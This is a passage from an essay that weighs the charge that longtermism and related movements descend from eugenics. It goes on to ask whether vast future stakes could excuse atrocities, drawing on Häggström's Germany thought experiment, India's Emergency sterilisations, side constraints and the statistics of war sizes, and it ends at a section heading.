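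4. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies offered a faster method than selective breeding. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanism grew out of it in the late 1980s.
5. Transhumanism is the "backbone" of seven overlapping movements that have driven the race to AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their initials spell TESCREAL.
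6. The racism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use talk of safety to avoid accountability.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which they can test. Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) also traces the history from Galton through second-wave eugenics to the seven movements.

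The steps from the early eugenicists to the seven movements are claims about descent, while the last step is a claim about what people believe and do now. Either could be true without the other, because a movement can abandon its founders' prejudices and its members can adopt prejudices that no founder held.

The best evidence of descent from eugenics is the career of the biologist Julian Huxley. According to Seen & Unseen, he coined the word "transhumanism" in 1951. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which summarises the paper, quotes his 1957 hope that the human species could transcend itself and notes that he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he told a symposium that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic" and called for new techniques of human reproduction. Krementsov (2018), in *Science of the Future*, also quotes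 him from that year on what deliberate effort might make of humanity over thousands of millions of years.

Transhumanism does have a prominent eugenicist among its founders, but longtermism's origins are more mixed. Parfit and Schell argued for the importance of future generations by thinking about nuclear war, without relying on Huxley or ideas about superior genes. Effective altruism owes more to Singer's writing on famine than to anyone in the Eugenics Society. Torres objects that Singer co-wrote a book in the 1980s defending infanticide for some disabled babies. This is a serious objection to Singer's views, but it isn't evidence of intellectual descent from Galton.

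### Brennan on the label

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two share some unusual assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, just as Republicans and Democrats share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice at once. The label can therefore help outsiders follow a conversation. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

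Globaia's summary partly answers this by saying that not everyone associated with the seven movements accepts every view, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. This reasonably defends the claim of descent. But a claim about ideologies cannot also show how common racism is among the people associated with the movements.

The claim that such prejudices are widespread needs different evidence. Torres wrote an article cataloguing shocking statements by people in these movements, and told Truthdig that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. The catalogue proves that the statements exist, but showing that AGI researchers are more prejudiced than people in similar jobs would take a survey that included other academics and engineers for comparison. It would also matter whether the prejudices affect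 what they build.

### What a bad ancestry proves

Eugenicists founded more than transhumanism. Galton introduced the idea of correlation, and two other eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, developed much of modern statistics. Medical trials rely on their work, but few people would call a cancer drug trial eugenic because of it. Huxley was the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. If intellectual descent from Huxley discredits the study of human extinction, it should also discredit wildlife conservation.

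The same argument can be used against causes that Gebru and Torres would presumably support. In a 2019 opinion, the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas used the history of eugenics, including *Buck v. Bell*, to warn that abortion can be a tool for eliminating children with unwanted traits. Opponents of abortion had been making similar claims for decades, and these have led seventeen states to ban abortions sought for such reasons. Science for the People describes Thomas's warning as using the survival of eugenic practices and beliefs as a weapon. The magazine is itself alarmed by new forms of eugenics, but it doesn't accept that a link to eugenics settles whether women should be able to end a pregnancy.

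The origins of a belief matter more when people have no independent reason to hold it. People can check the danger of nuclear war or engineered disease without reading Huxley. It is harder to check the idea that humanity would waste its potential by staying human, which Bostrom built into his category of "crunches". Readers who learn that eugenicists first made this idea attractive have good reason to ask for an argument and to notice if none is given. They might accept the usual case for preventing extinction but drop "posthumanity" from what they want to protect.

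### Choice without coercion

Transhumanists often reply that eugenics was wrong because governments forced people, whereas transhumanists want parents to decide. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres says that it is uncontroversial to call transhumanism "liberal eugenics" and that a liberal programme would in practice restrict freedom.

"Uncontroversially" is too strong, because many transhumanists reject the label. But the reply about coercion is weaker than it looks. Eugenicists also relied on persuasion, through sermons and prizes for healthy families, and Galton's own programme was mostly voluntary. The Pharos (2026), the magazine of a medical honour society, defines eugenic thinking without mentioning force. It describes eugenic thinking as valuing lives differently because of heritable traits, disability, race or some other supposed measure of fitness, and using that ranking to advantage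 or disadvantage people through regulation. By this definition, a government could act eugenically without forcing anyone, and the sentence in Bostrom's email would be bigotry but not eugenics, since he attached no policy to it.

Disability scholars object to eugenics more for ranking people than for coercing them. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson argues that a "eugenic logic", the idea that the world would be better without disability, survives in ordinary medicine. Denmark offers every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome, and nearly all those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. Nobody forces them to, but a Dane with Down's syndrome can still see that the health service pays to find people like him before birth and that almost all couples decide against having a child like him.

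Some prevention escapes this objection. A woman who takes folic acid to protect her baby from spina bifida helps a child she will have anyway. Choosing between embryos, by contrast, replaces one possible child with another, so it can't benefit the child who is never born. The case for it has to be that the other child's life will go better, or that life will be easier for the family. Parents can believe this without contempt for anyone, just as people can hope for a healthy baby without despising the sick. But whatever the parents' motives, disabled people may still be harmed if schools and hospitals give less attention to a condition as it becomes rarer.

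Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and elsewhere for an end to attempts to control nature. Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than intended, but rightly objects that ventilators and intensive care for premature babies are attempts to control nature, and that many disabled people would die without them. Concern for disabled people is therefore a reason to judge each technology separately. It supports ventilators, and it counts against a screening programme only if the programme makes disabled people's lives worse.

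### Cleverer children as an answer to AI

Recent proposals to make people more intelligent have brought the accusation of eugenics closer to the debate on existential risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to advanced AI and suggest that smarter humans might later solve the problems that today's researchers cannot. Embryo selection is one possible way to increase human intelligence.

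Selecting embryos for intelligence would have modest effects at first. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of two embryos would raise IQ by about 4 points on average, and choosing the best of ten by between 11 and 12. They assumed that genetic tests could detect all the relevant additive genetic variation. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the tests then available. Gene editing could in principle do more, but it could also introduce new errors that the child might pass on. A child conceived today is unlikely to be doing advanced research before about 2050, so using either method to produce more capable researchers makes sense only if something delays AI for decades.

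*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, defends reproductive genetics but says eugenics went about as badly for society as it could have. It proposes to identify the ideas that led eugenicists to abuse people, negate each one, and build the negations into a new ideology. The post admits that such safeguards probably cannot be complete.

Defenders of parental choice can normally say that embryo selection concerns one family and that the state has no interest in which embryo a couple picks. The AI argument makes this safeguard harder to keep, because the state does have an interest if humanity's survival depends on having more brilliant people. A government that believed this might start by paying for embryo selection and later disapprove of couples who refused it. Galton also thought the nation needed more children from its ablest people.

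This strengthens the claim that some present aims are eugenic, at least in the sense of positive eugenics. It does not strengthen the claim of descent from eugenics, or show that advocates want to coerce anyone or reduce anyone else's births. It also has little bearing on people who want to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. The accusation is strongest against those who want to raise intelligence for the sake of humanity as a whole and have no rule that would stop a government from pressing parents to help.

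### A mistake that educated people shared

Eugenics is also a warning that applies regardless of anyone's intellectual ancestry. Its supporters included leading biologists, progressive politicians and clergymen. Holmes was one of America's most admired judges, and Louis Brandeis, a hero of the progressives, joined his opinion in *Buck v. Bell*.

Some of their mistakes were visible at the time. Many eugenicists believed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which causes a condition only in people who inherit two copies. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how slowly sterilisation would work if they were right. Most copies of a rare recessive gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. If one person in 100 had the condition and none of them had children, it would take about 22 generations to reduce the figure to one in 1,000, and nearly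 70 more to reach one in 10,000. Despite this result, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927.

Not everybody believed in eugenics. G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, and the Pope condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. The reformers who supported eugenics could have listened to people outside their own circle, but mostly they didn't.

Some longtermists say they have already learned this lesson. They often cite *Yes, We Have Noticed the Skulls* (2017), in which the blogger Scott Alexander responded to comparisons of rationalists to earlier movements that had ended badly. He said rationalists had heard the obvious criticisms and had been trying to avoid those mistakes from the beginning. Longtermists who apply this to eugenics admit that people ought to worry about a mostly white, Western and male group planning everybody's future, but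 they point to their movement's record of giving to the world's poor and inviting criticism.

That record is some evidence of having learned from the past, but Huxley's career shows how little awareness of past abuses can achieve. He co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), which attacked Nazi race theory, and he knew better than most what racists had done with biology. Yet in 1962 he still warned that civilisation was becoming dysgenic, a mistake he had kept from eugenics after recognising another. A policy that a movement dropped because outsiders objected would be better evidence that it had learned.

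### Whose blind spot

Williams (2015) generalizes this kind of warning in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, arguing that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale, for which many members of a society share responsibility.

His first reason is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things while believing it had the right values. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

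Eugenics, which Williams does not discuss, is a good reply to the possible objection that Rome had no free press or universities to correct it. The United States, Sweden and Denmark had both, and their professors often led the campaign for eugenics.

The other reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. We may be wrong about animals, prisons, poverty or abortion. If you are 95 per cent sure, on each of 15 independent issues, that your society is not making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that it is making none is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. It is therefore more likely than not to be making at least one.

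The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related:

| Relation between the 15 possible mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 75% |
| Independent | 54% |
| They all occur together or not at all | 5% |

Williams notes that some mistakes exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. This raises the chance of making at least one mistake. But a society that reasons well about prisons may also reason well about poverty, which lowers that chance. The multiplication alone therefore doesn't show that a catastrophe is probable, but it does show that being confident on each issue isn't enough to rule one out. The case in the last row isn't very comforting either, because there a society that is wrong about anything is wrong about everything.

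Effective altruists have taken up Williams's argument. Linch (2019) says in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* that an outline of the paper, written for a local discussion group, gradually spread through the movement. A later forum post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives factory farming as an actual example. That may well be right, but the movement already opposes factory farming. The argument is more uncomfortable when people apply it to their own favourite causes. Williams asks his readers to do this by imagining a society organised exactly as they think best, then asking what could still be terribly wrong with it.

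Longtermists might find that they let living people die because they badly overestimated the importance of people who may never exist. Their critics might find that they ignored a real danger to everyone because they disliked the people who warned about it. Williams's list includes both possibilities, since he mentions over a billion people who are desperately poor or oppressed as well as the choice between a future of billions of happy colonies and an early extinction. We cannot tell from his argument which mistake we are making.

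Williams's argument favours policies that people can later reverse. He criticises the Corwin Amendment of 1861, which Congress passed but the states never ratified, because it would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Extinction would end all chance of correcting mistakes, and a permanent tyranny would end most of it, so the argument gives people a reason to prevent both even if they reject the total view and transhumanism. Williams considers letting humanity die out to avoid doing further wrong, but rejects this because people would then never fulfil their duties to make the world better. The case for reversible policies also implies that nobody should commit humanity to one idea of what posthumans ought to be like. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974, but the repeal did not restore Carrie Buck's ability to have children.

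Williams also recommends faster intellectual progress, which he thinks could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He would consider concentrating education on the most talented children, and using medicine to keep people productive instead of prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying, if these measures would work. They aren't eugenics, because he doesn't propose to control who has children, but ranking patients by their usefulness is one of the habits that made eugenics dangerous. He concedes that such extreme measures might be among the wrongs that later generations have to undo.

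## Whether enormous future stakes can excuse atrocity

Williams would consider sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up intellectual progress. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake might accept much worse. Peter Singer (2021) warned of this danger in *The hinge of history*. He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of all history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people they considered racially inferior.

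Singer did not suggest that anyone who now believes in the hinge of history would condone atrocities. But he added that Marx never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people. Singer's comparison concerns what an idea might lead later followers to do.

*The Better Angels of Our Nature*, by Pinker, describes how the promise of a utopia can be used to excuse mass killing. On this reasoning, everyone in a utopia is happy forever, so its value is infinite. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and if the number saved were infinite, killing a few million could seem justified. Anyone who opposes the utopia is preventing infinite happiness, and so must be extremely wicked. Pinker also feared utopias because they follow a blueprint that some groups of people don't fit.

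Pinker's calculation has the same form as Bostrom's, with infinity in place of 10^16, but it does not fully explain past killings. The Shakers, an American sect, believed they were building heaven on earth but committed no mass killings, perhaps partly because they had no army. Some mass killers promised no utopia. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide of 1994, for example, told Hutus that the Tutsi were coming to enslave or kill them.

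Fear of an enemy explains the Nazi case better than the promise of a thousand-year Reich does. The historian Timothy Snyder argues in *Commemorative causality* that the Holocaust would not have happened if Hitler had not seen Jews as a global threat to Germany and presented them to others that way. He adds that this alone was not enough to cause it.

### Killing to prevent a future threat

Dirk Moses built a general theory on this kind of fear in *The Problems of Genocide* (2021). He argues that perpetrators of mass killing have often wanted "permanent security", meaning safety from possible future dangers as well as present ones. He took the phrase from Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a unit that murdered about 90,000 people, most of them Jews, in the occupied Soviet Union. At his trial in Nuremberg, Ohlendorf said his men had shot children because the children would grow up and, since the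 Germans had killed their parents, would be no less dangerous than their parents.

Stalin's terror is another atrocity that was defended by pointing to a future threat. Soviet police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Vyacheslav Molotov, once Stalin's prime minister, still maintained in old age that the terror had removed potential traitors before the coming war.

Ohlendorf was on trial for his life, so he had a motive to present the murders as strategy. His explanation also leaves out why the killers considered Jewish children a danger, and for that we need the antisemitism that Snyder describes. But the theory does explain why this kind of killing has no natural limit, since a government that wants to be safe from every possible future threat can always find more people to fear.

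Moses also describes a liberal form of permanent security, in which states claim to protect humanity as a whole and regard the civilian deaths they cause as acceptable. This form is closer to longtermism. Ord calls the goal of reducing existential risk and keeping it low "existential security". The resemblance goes beyond the name, because anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10^16 future lives needs the risk of extinction to stay close to zero, and so has a reason to worry about very small dangers. The means differ, since people can develop vaccines or dismantle warheads without treating any group of people as the threat.

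### Destroying Germany to stop one person

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagines a case in which a group of people does seem to be the threat. The American president learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to wipe out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, but the president could kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile series of blog posts about the book, reports that Häggström thinks Bostrom's calculation makes bombing an easy decision, but that he himself would refuse to do it.

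Germany has about 83 million inhabitants. One millionth of Bostrom's 10^16 lives is ten billion, so on his figure bombing Germany would save 120 times as many lives in expectation as it would take. On Thorstad's model with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the lost future is 10 trillion lives. One millionth of that is 10 million, fewer than the bombing would kill, so even a president who cared only about total lives should not bomb Germany. If only living people count, the threat would kill 8,300 people in expectation. The case for bombing therefore depends on the same optimistic forecast as the comparison with 143 million Second World Wars.

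Even with that forecast, the calculation leaves out the risk from the attack itself. A nuclear attack on a country in the middle of Europe would surely raise the chance of a wider nuclear war, and of extinction, by more than one in a million. Debunking Denialism also points out that one can invent any number of similar scenarios. If the president had the same suspicion about every other country and bombed them all, he would cause the extinction he was trying to prevent.

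These are good reasons for the president not to bomb, but they don't explain why bombing is wrong. They wouldn't apply if the lunatic lived on a remote island and the president could kill its 5,000 inhabitants without anyone else noticing. Most people think killing the islanders on a one-in-a-million suspicion would be monstrous too.

In a Current Affairs essay, Torres cites Häggström's worry about political leaders who take Bostrom's argument to heart, and warns of "genocidally catastrophic consequences". In the forum discussion *Phil Torres’ article*, Häggström complained that Torres repeatedly cites his work in a way that wrongly suggests he too opposes longtermism. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) found Häggström's position less clear, writing in a review of Häggström's book that he seems to accept that we should spend nearly all available resources on preventing extinction,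 yet resists the conclusion.

### Sterilisation in India

Governments have acted on forecasts of global disaster, though nobody has faced Häggström's choice. The American biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

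In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes. Officials had quotas to fill. Some states withheld teachers' salaries until they brought in enough people, and local officials refused licences or ration cards to men who would not have the operation. In some villages the police rounded men up. Indian government figures, by financial year, show what happened:

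| April to March | Sterilisations (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 3.1 |
| 1973–74 | 0.9 |
| 1974–75 | 1.4 |
| 1975–76 | 2.7 |
| 1976–77 | 8.3 |
| 1977–78 | 0.9 |

Doctors sterilised about 11 million people during the two years of India's Emergency, more than 25 times as many as under the Nazi law. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Nobody knows how many of the 11 million had a real choice, since some came for the payment and police pressured others.

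Historians disagree about how far the forecasts caused this. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) emphasises the international movement for population control, whose foundations and agencies spread the idea of an emergency and helped pay for India's programme. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India in small batches, partly to pressure its government over population. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, visited in November 1976, at the height of the campaign, and praised the government's political will.

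However, India had begun its family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before Ehrlich's book, and its officials had their own fears about population growth. In 1974 the health minister, Karan Singh, was still associated with the slogan that development is the best contraceptive. In 1976 he announced a policy that let states make sterilisation compulsory. Population forecasts had hardly changed since 1974, but the government had suspended civil liberties.

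This second explanation probably accounts for most of the coercion. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and sterilisations fell by almost nine tenths the next year, although the population was still growing. The government had already run a very large programme before the Emergency, with 3.1 million operations in 1972–73, many of them in mass camps that offered cash and gifts. So the forecasts probably gave the government its aim, some of its money and a respectable excuse, while emergency rule allowed it to force people on such a scale.

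Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s was also wrong, partly because farmers grew much more food. Even if he had been right, sterilising a man in 1976 would have done almost nothing to relieve a famine in 1977, because nearly everyone who needed food was already alive.

### Similarities and differences

The table compares the three historical cases with longtermism:

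| | Stalin's terror | Nazi genocide | Sterilisation in India | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope or fear | Communism; traitors in a coming war | A racial empire; a Jewish world enemy | Mass famine | A vast, good future; extinction |
| Certainty | Laws of history | Treated as fact | Forecasts stated with confidence | Probabilities, some of them tiny |
| State power | Dictatorship | Dictatorship | Emergency rule | Money and advice |
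| Named enemy | "Enemies of the people" | Jews above all | None, though the poor suffered most | None |
| View of the victims | Traitors | Less than human | Backward and too numerous | Everyone counts equally |

People who admit they may be wrong are less likely to kill for their beliefs, so longtermists' habit of talking in probabilities is some protection against atrocity. That protection disappears if they always choose whatever has the highest expected value, because a one-in-a-million chance then counts as much as a certainty when the stakes are a million times larger.

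Equal concern for everyone protects much better against genocide than against mass sterilisation of the kind carried out in India. Nobody who thought a Jewish child mattered as much as a German one could have obeyed Ohlendorf. But an official can believe that every Indian counts equally and still decide that preventing a famine justifies a few million vasectomies.

The lack of a named enemy is also a weaker safeguard against atrocity than it seems. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended keeping a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action", in case a state develops a technology that threatens everyone and no international agreement can stop it. Many governments already claim a similar right against hostile nuclear programmes, and Bostrom was not talking about killing civilians. Still, once a danger is linked to a particular country, people may come to see its inhabitants as part of the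 threat.

The Indian figures show how much state power matters, and longtermists don't control a state. Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, thinks Torres misreads philosophy papers as policy advice, and jokes that by this standard we should worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Torres answers that the study of existential risk aims to change the world as well as describe it, and has already influenced people as powerful as Elon Musk. That is a fair answer, though it doesn't establish a willingness to kill.

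The closest real test involves theft. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave large sums to longtermist causes, told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2022 that he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. The next year, a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. We can't tell whether his moral theory or simple recklessness led him to do it, but his case shows that someone with such views can also have a great deal of power.

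### Whether the objection is only about consequentialism

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield replies that the Germany case is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. He adds that the accusation is an odd one to make against people who give such priority to peace and disarmament.

He is right that the problem arises even if we count only living people. If the lunatic had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, bombing Germany would save more living people, in expectation, than it killed. The break-even chance is 1 per cent, because Germans are about 1 per cent of humanity. Counting Bostrom's future lives lowers it to one in 120 million. So even if the objection applies to every consequentialist theory, it applies about a million times more strongly to one that counts those lives.

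One participant in the forum discussion thought that conflicts between present and future people hardly ever arise in practice, because preventing pandemics or nuclear war is a good use of money even if only living people matter. Another replied that in that case, either longtermists aren't really acting on their theory or they haven't noticed the conflicts. The first participant suggested instead that the best ways found so far of protecting the future may also be good for living people. That would explain why the problem hasn't come up yet, but it could still arise with future proposals.

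Singer wants people who try to prevent extinction to focus on means that also help present and near-future people. Such a condition would exclude bombing Germany and allow most of what longtermists now fund. He also claims that reducing poverty and widening access to education would improve humanity's long-term prospects about as much as nearly any other policy. This second claim is harder to believe, since vaccine research seems a more direct defence against an engineered disease than primary education.

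A third participant feared that the wording of Greaves and MacAskill's paper might persuade later longtermists that atrocities were justified, particularly because the probabilities are so subjective. Another reader noted that a newer version omits the sentence about ignoring the first hundred or thousand years. This revision removes dangerous wording but does not change the paper's calculations.

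Bostrom can reply that he described maxipok as a rule of thumb, which leaves room for other moral ends. Balwit makes a related point about the line where Bostrom ranks reducing existential risk as priorities one to four. Torres left out the words "for standard utilitarians", and Balwit thinks Bostrom was exploring what follows from utilitarianism without endorsing it.

A rule of thumb is harmless enough as a guide to where to send a donation, but Bostrom does not say when to abandon it. If the other moral ends are only weighed against 10^16 lives, they will always lose. His qualification therefore protects the Germans only if some moral considerations should not be weighed at all.

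### Constraints when the stakes are nearly unlimited

Häggström's own reason for refusing to bomb is of this kind, since he thinks some acts are impermissible whatever their expected value. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick. Debunking Denialism accuses Häggström of inconsistency because he still uses expected value elsewhere. But a surgeon can, without contradiction, use statistics to choose between treatments and refuse to kill a healthy patient, even while agreeing that the patient's organs would save five others.

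Greaves and MacAskill also allow for constraints. They argue that we ought to do what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high, there are no serious side constraints and the personal sacrifices are minor. Decisions about where to donate usually meet these conditions, but bombing a country does not.

But most people who believe in constraints think they give way when the stakes are high enough. Nozick himself left open whether one may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". If killing one innocent person is permissible to save a million others, and the ratio stays the same, then killing 83 million is permissible to save 83 trillion. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives is more than a hundred times that. Torres thinks the number of future people could be infinite, in which case no finite limit would hold.

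A defender of constraints should reply that whether a constraint gives way depends on probability as well as the size of the stakes. In Häggström's case, 999,999 times out of a million, the president kills 83 million people for nothing. The defender can reasonably hold that a constraint gives way only when the killing is necessary and very likely to work, and that no stakes, however large, make up for a tiny chance of success. This position departs from expected-value reasoning, as does accepting any such constraint in the first place.

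In the remaining case, the president knows for certain that humanity will die unless he bombs. The Germans would then die whatever he did, and only someone who thinks the constraint is absolute would insist that he let everyone else die with them. Many people will accept an exception here, but it is of little use to real governments, which never have that kind of certainty, though some have claimed to.

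Consequentialists often defend a strict ban on mass killing by appealing to human error. Suppose a thousand governments each became convinced that only killing 83 million people could save humanity, and one of them was right. If only living people count, the ban is much better, because it results in 8.3 billion deaths, while letting every government go ahead results in 83 billion. If 10^16 future lives would also be lost under the ban, the result reverses, so human error is not enough to justify the ban when the stakes are this large. A longtermist who relies on consequences alone has to argue that governments willing to kill on this scale make extinction more likely, which is plausible but does not protect the islanders.

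Moral uncertainty is another common reply. If the president isn't sure that the total view is correct, perhaps he should not kill anyone because of it. But this depends on how he handles the uncertainty. If he multiplies the value of each outcome by his confidence in the theory, then even 1 per cent confidence in the total view counts as 100 million lives in favour of bombing, more than the population of Germany. He would also have to weigh the theories that forbid killing, and nobody knows how to convert a violated right into a number of lives. Bostrom and Ord have suggested treating moral theories like parties in a parliament, each with seats in proportion to its plausibility. On that method, 1 per cent confidence in the total view could not justify a massacre, however many lives were at stake.

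### The cost of refusing to weigh risks

Ignoring a large danger can also kill, so there is a risk in distrusting all such calculations. In 1974, the year before the Emergency began, India had one of the worst smallpox epidemics of the century. Smallpox vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients, so health officials knew that their campaign would cause some deaths. The historian Paul Greenough has described how teams in the last stages of the campaign sometimes broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. India recorded its last case in 1975, and the disease, which had killed some 300 million people worldwide in the twentieth century, was soon eradicated worldwide.

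The vaccination teams had a far better case for using force than Sanjay Gandhi did, though perhaps they could have managed without it, and Greenough thinks it left lasting resentment. Smallpox was already killing people, the vaccine was known to work within days, and someone who refused it could infect the neighbours. The injection also protected the person who received it, whereas the sterilisers took away people's fertility for the supposed good of others.

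A side constraint against killing doesn't forbid a vaccination campaign, since imposing a one-in-a-million risk on people for their own protection differs from choosing victims. It also doesn't forbid spending heavily to guard against improbable disasters. It only limits what a government may do to people in the process, so the objection that constraints prevent us from taking large risks seriously is mostly mistaken.

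### Fear of catastrophe as a road to tyranny

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that trying to prevent catastrophe will lead to world tyranny. He gave the keynote address at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit, as Torres notes, but has since become an unusual critic of the movement. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that the default political answer to every existential risk is world government. He put this in Christian terms, saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising people peace and safety.

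That autumn he gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco. According to press reports based on recordings, he said that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, and named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. In October 2025 he and Sam Wolfe published *Voyages to the End of the World* in First Things. The works they discuss include the comic *Watchmen*, in which a man murders millions of New Yorkers to frighten the superpowers into peace.

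Others have made the same point in secular terms. In 2023 the computer scientist Jeremy Howard warned that strict licensing of powerful AI models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to use them.

Thiel's warning has so far been a poor prediction about world government. People have feared nuclear war since 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused, and states went on to sign a series of treaties while keeping their armies. The warning has been more accurate about national governments. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933, and the fear of a communist uprising, to suspend civil liberties within a day.

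Thiel can also cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks what would happen if anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, and describes a system in which everyone wears a device that films and records them. Bostrom presented this as a possible response to an extreme situation and admitted that such a system could make tyranny more likely. Torres agrees with Thiel about very little, but finds the system just as alarming.

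Belfield thinks Bostrom is worrying about the wrong people. Existential risks so far have come mostly from state militaries and large companies, and he expects the same of new biotechnology and AI. Watching every private citizen would therefore do little good and enormous harm. This is a good answer as long as those facts hold. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and failed, partly because it used a harmless strain, but a small group with better tools might succeed. Belfield's argument would then be much weaker, and anyone who objected to total surveillance would have to rely on people's right not to live under it.

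Thiel's warning is open to the same abuse as the reasoning he attacks. If a permanent tyranny would deprive humanity of its whole future, then even a one-in-a-million chance that a safety rule leads to tyranny could outweigh all the lives the rule would save. Thiel has also given his argument an enemy, which longtermism lacks, by comparing named people to the Antichrist. When Douthat asked him whether the Antichrist might be pleased with what Palantir had built, Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing.

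## What past wars can tell us about catastrophes that have not happened

Thiel fears a permanent world tyranny, and the people he criticises fear extinction. Neither has happened, so nobody can estimate how likely either is by counting past cases. Some researchers study the sizes of all recorded wars and extrapolate to larger ones. Others pick a single event, such as the outbreak of war in 1914 or the building of the atomic bomb, and argue that the next catastrophe could happen in a similar way.

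### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

Extrapolation depends on how fast wars become rarer as they become larger. Suppose that 1,000 wars each killed at least 10,000 people, and that 300 of them killed at least 100,000. Two very different patterns fit those numbers. The number of wars with at least a given death toll might fall to 30% of its previous value each time that toll rises by 90,000, or each time it is multiplied by ten.

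| Deaths of at least | Wars left, if every extra 90,000 deaths leaves three tenths | Wars left, if every tenfold rise leaves three tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 90 |
| 10 million | practically none | 27 |
| 100 million | practically none | 8 |

Statisticians call the pattern in the last column heavy-tailed. Human heights don't follow this pattern, so nobody is ten metres tall. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a heavy-tailed distribution of heights with the same average. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

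In the last column, each tenfold step contains three tenths as many wars as the one before, but each war kills about ten times as many people, so each step adds about three times as many deaths. A few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, and the average toll jumps whenever the record becomes long enough to include a bigger war.

The share of wars that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*a*. In the example *a* is about 0.52, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is 1 or less, the average death toll has no finite value unless the size of wars is limited, as it is by the world's population.

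The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that wars follow a pattern like this. He also thought that they start at random, at a constant average rate.

### Two estimates of how large wars can get

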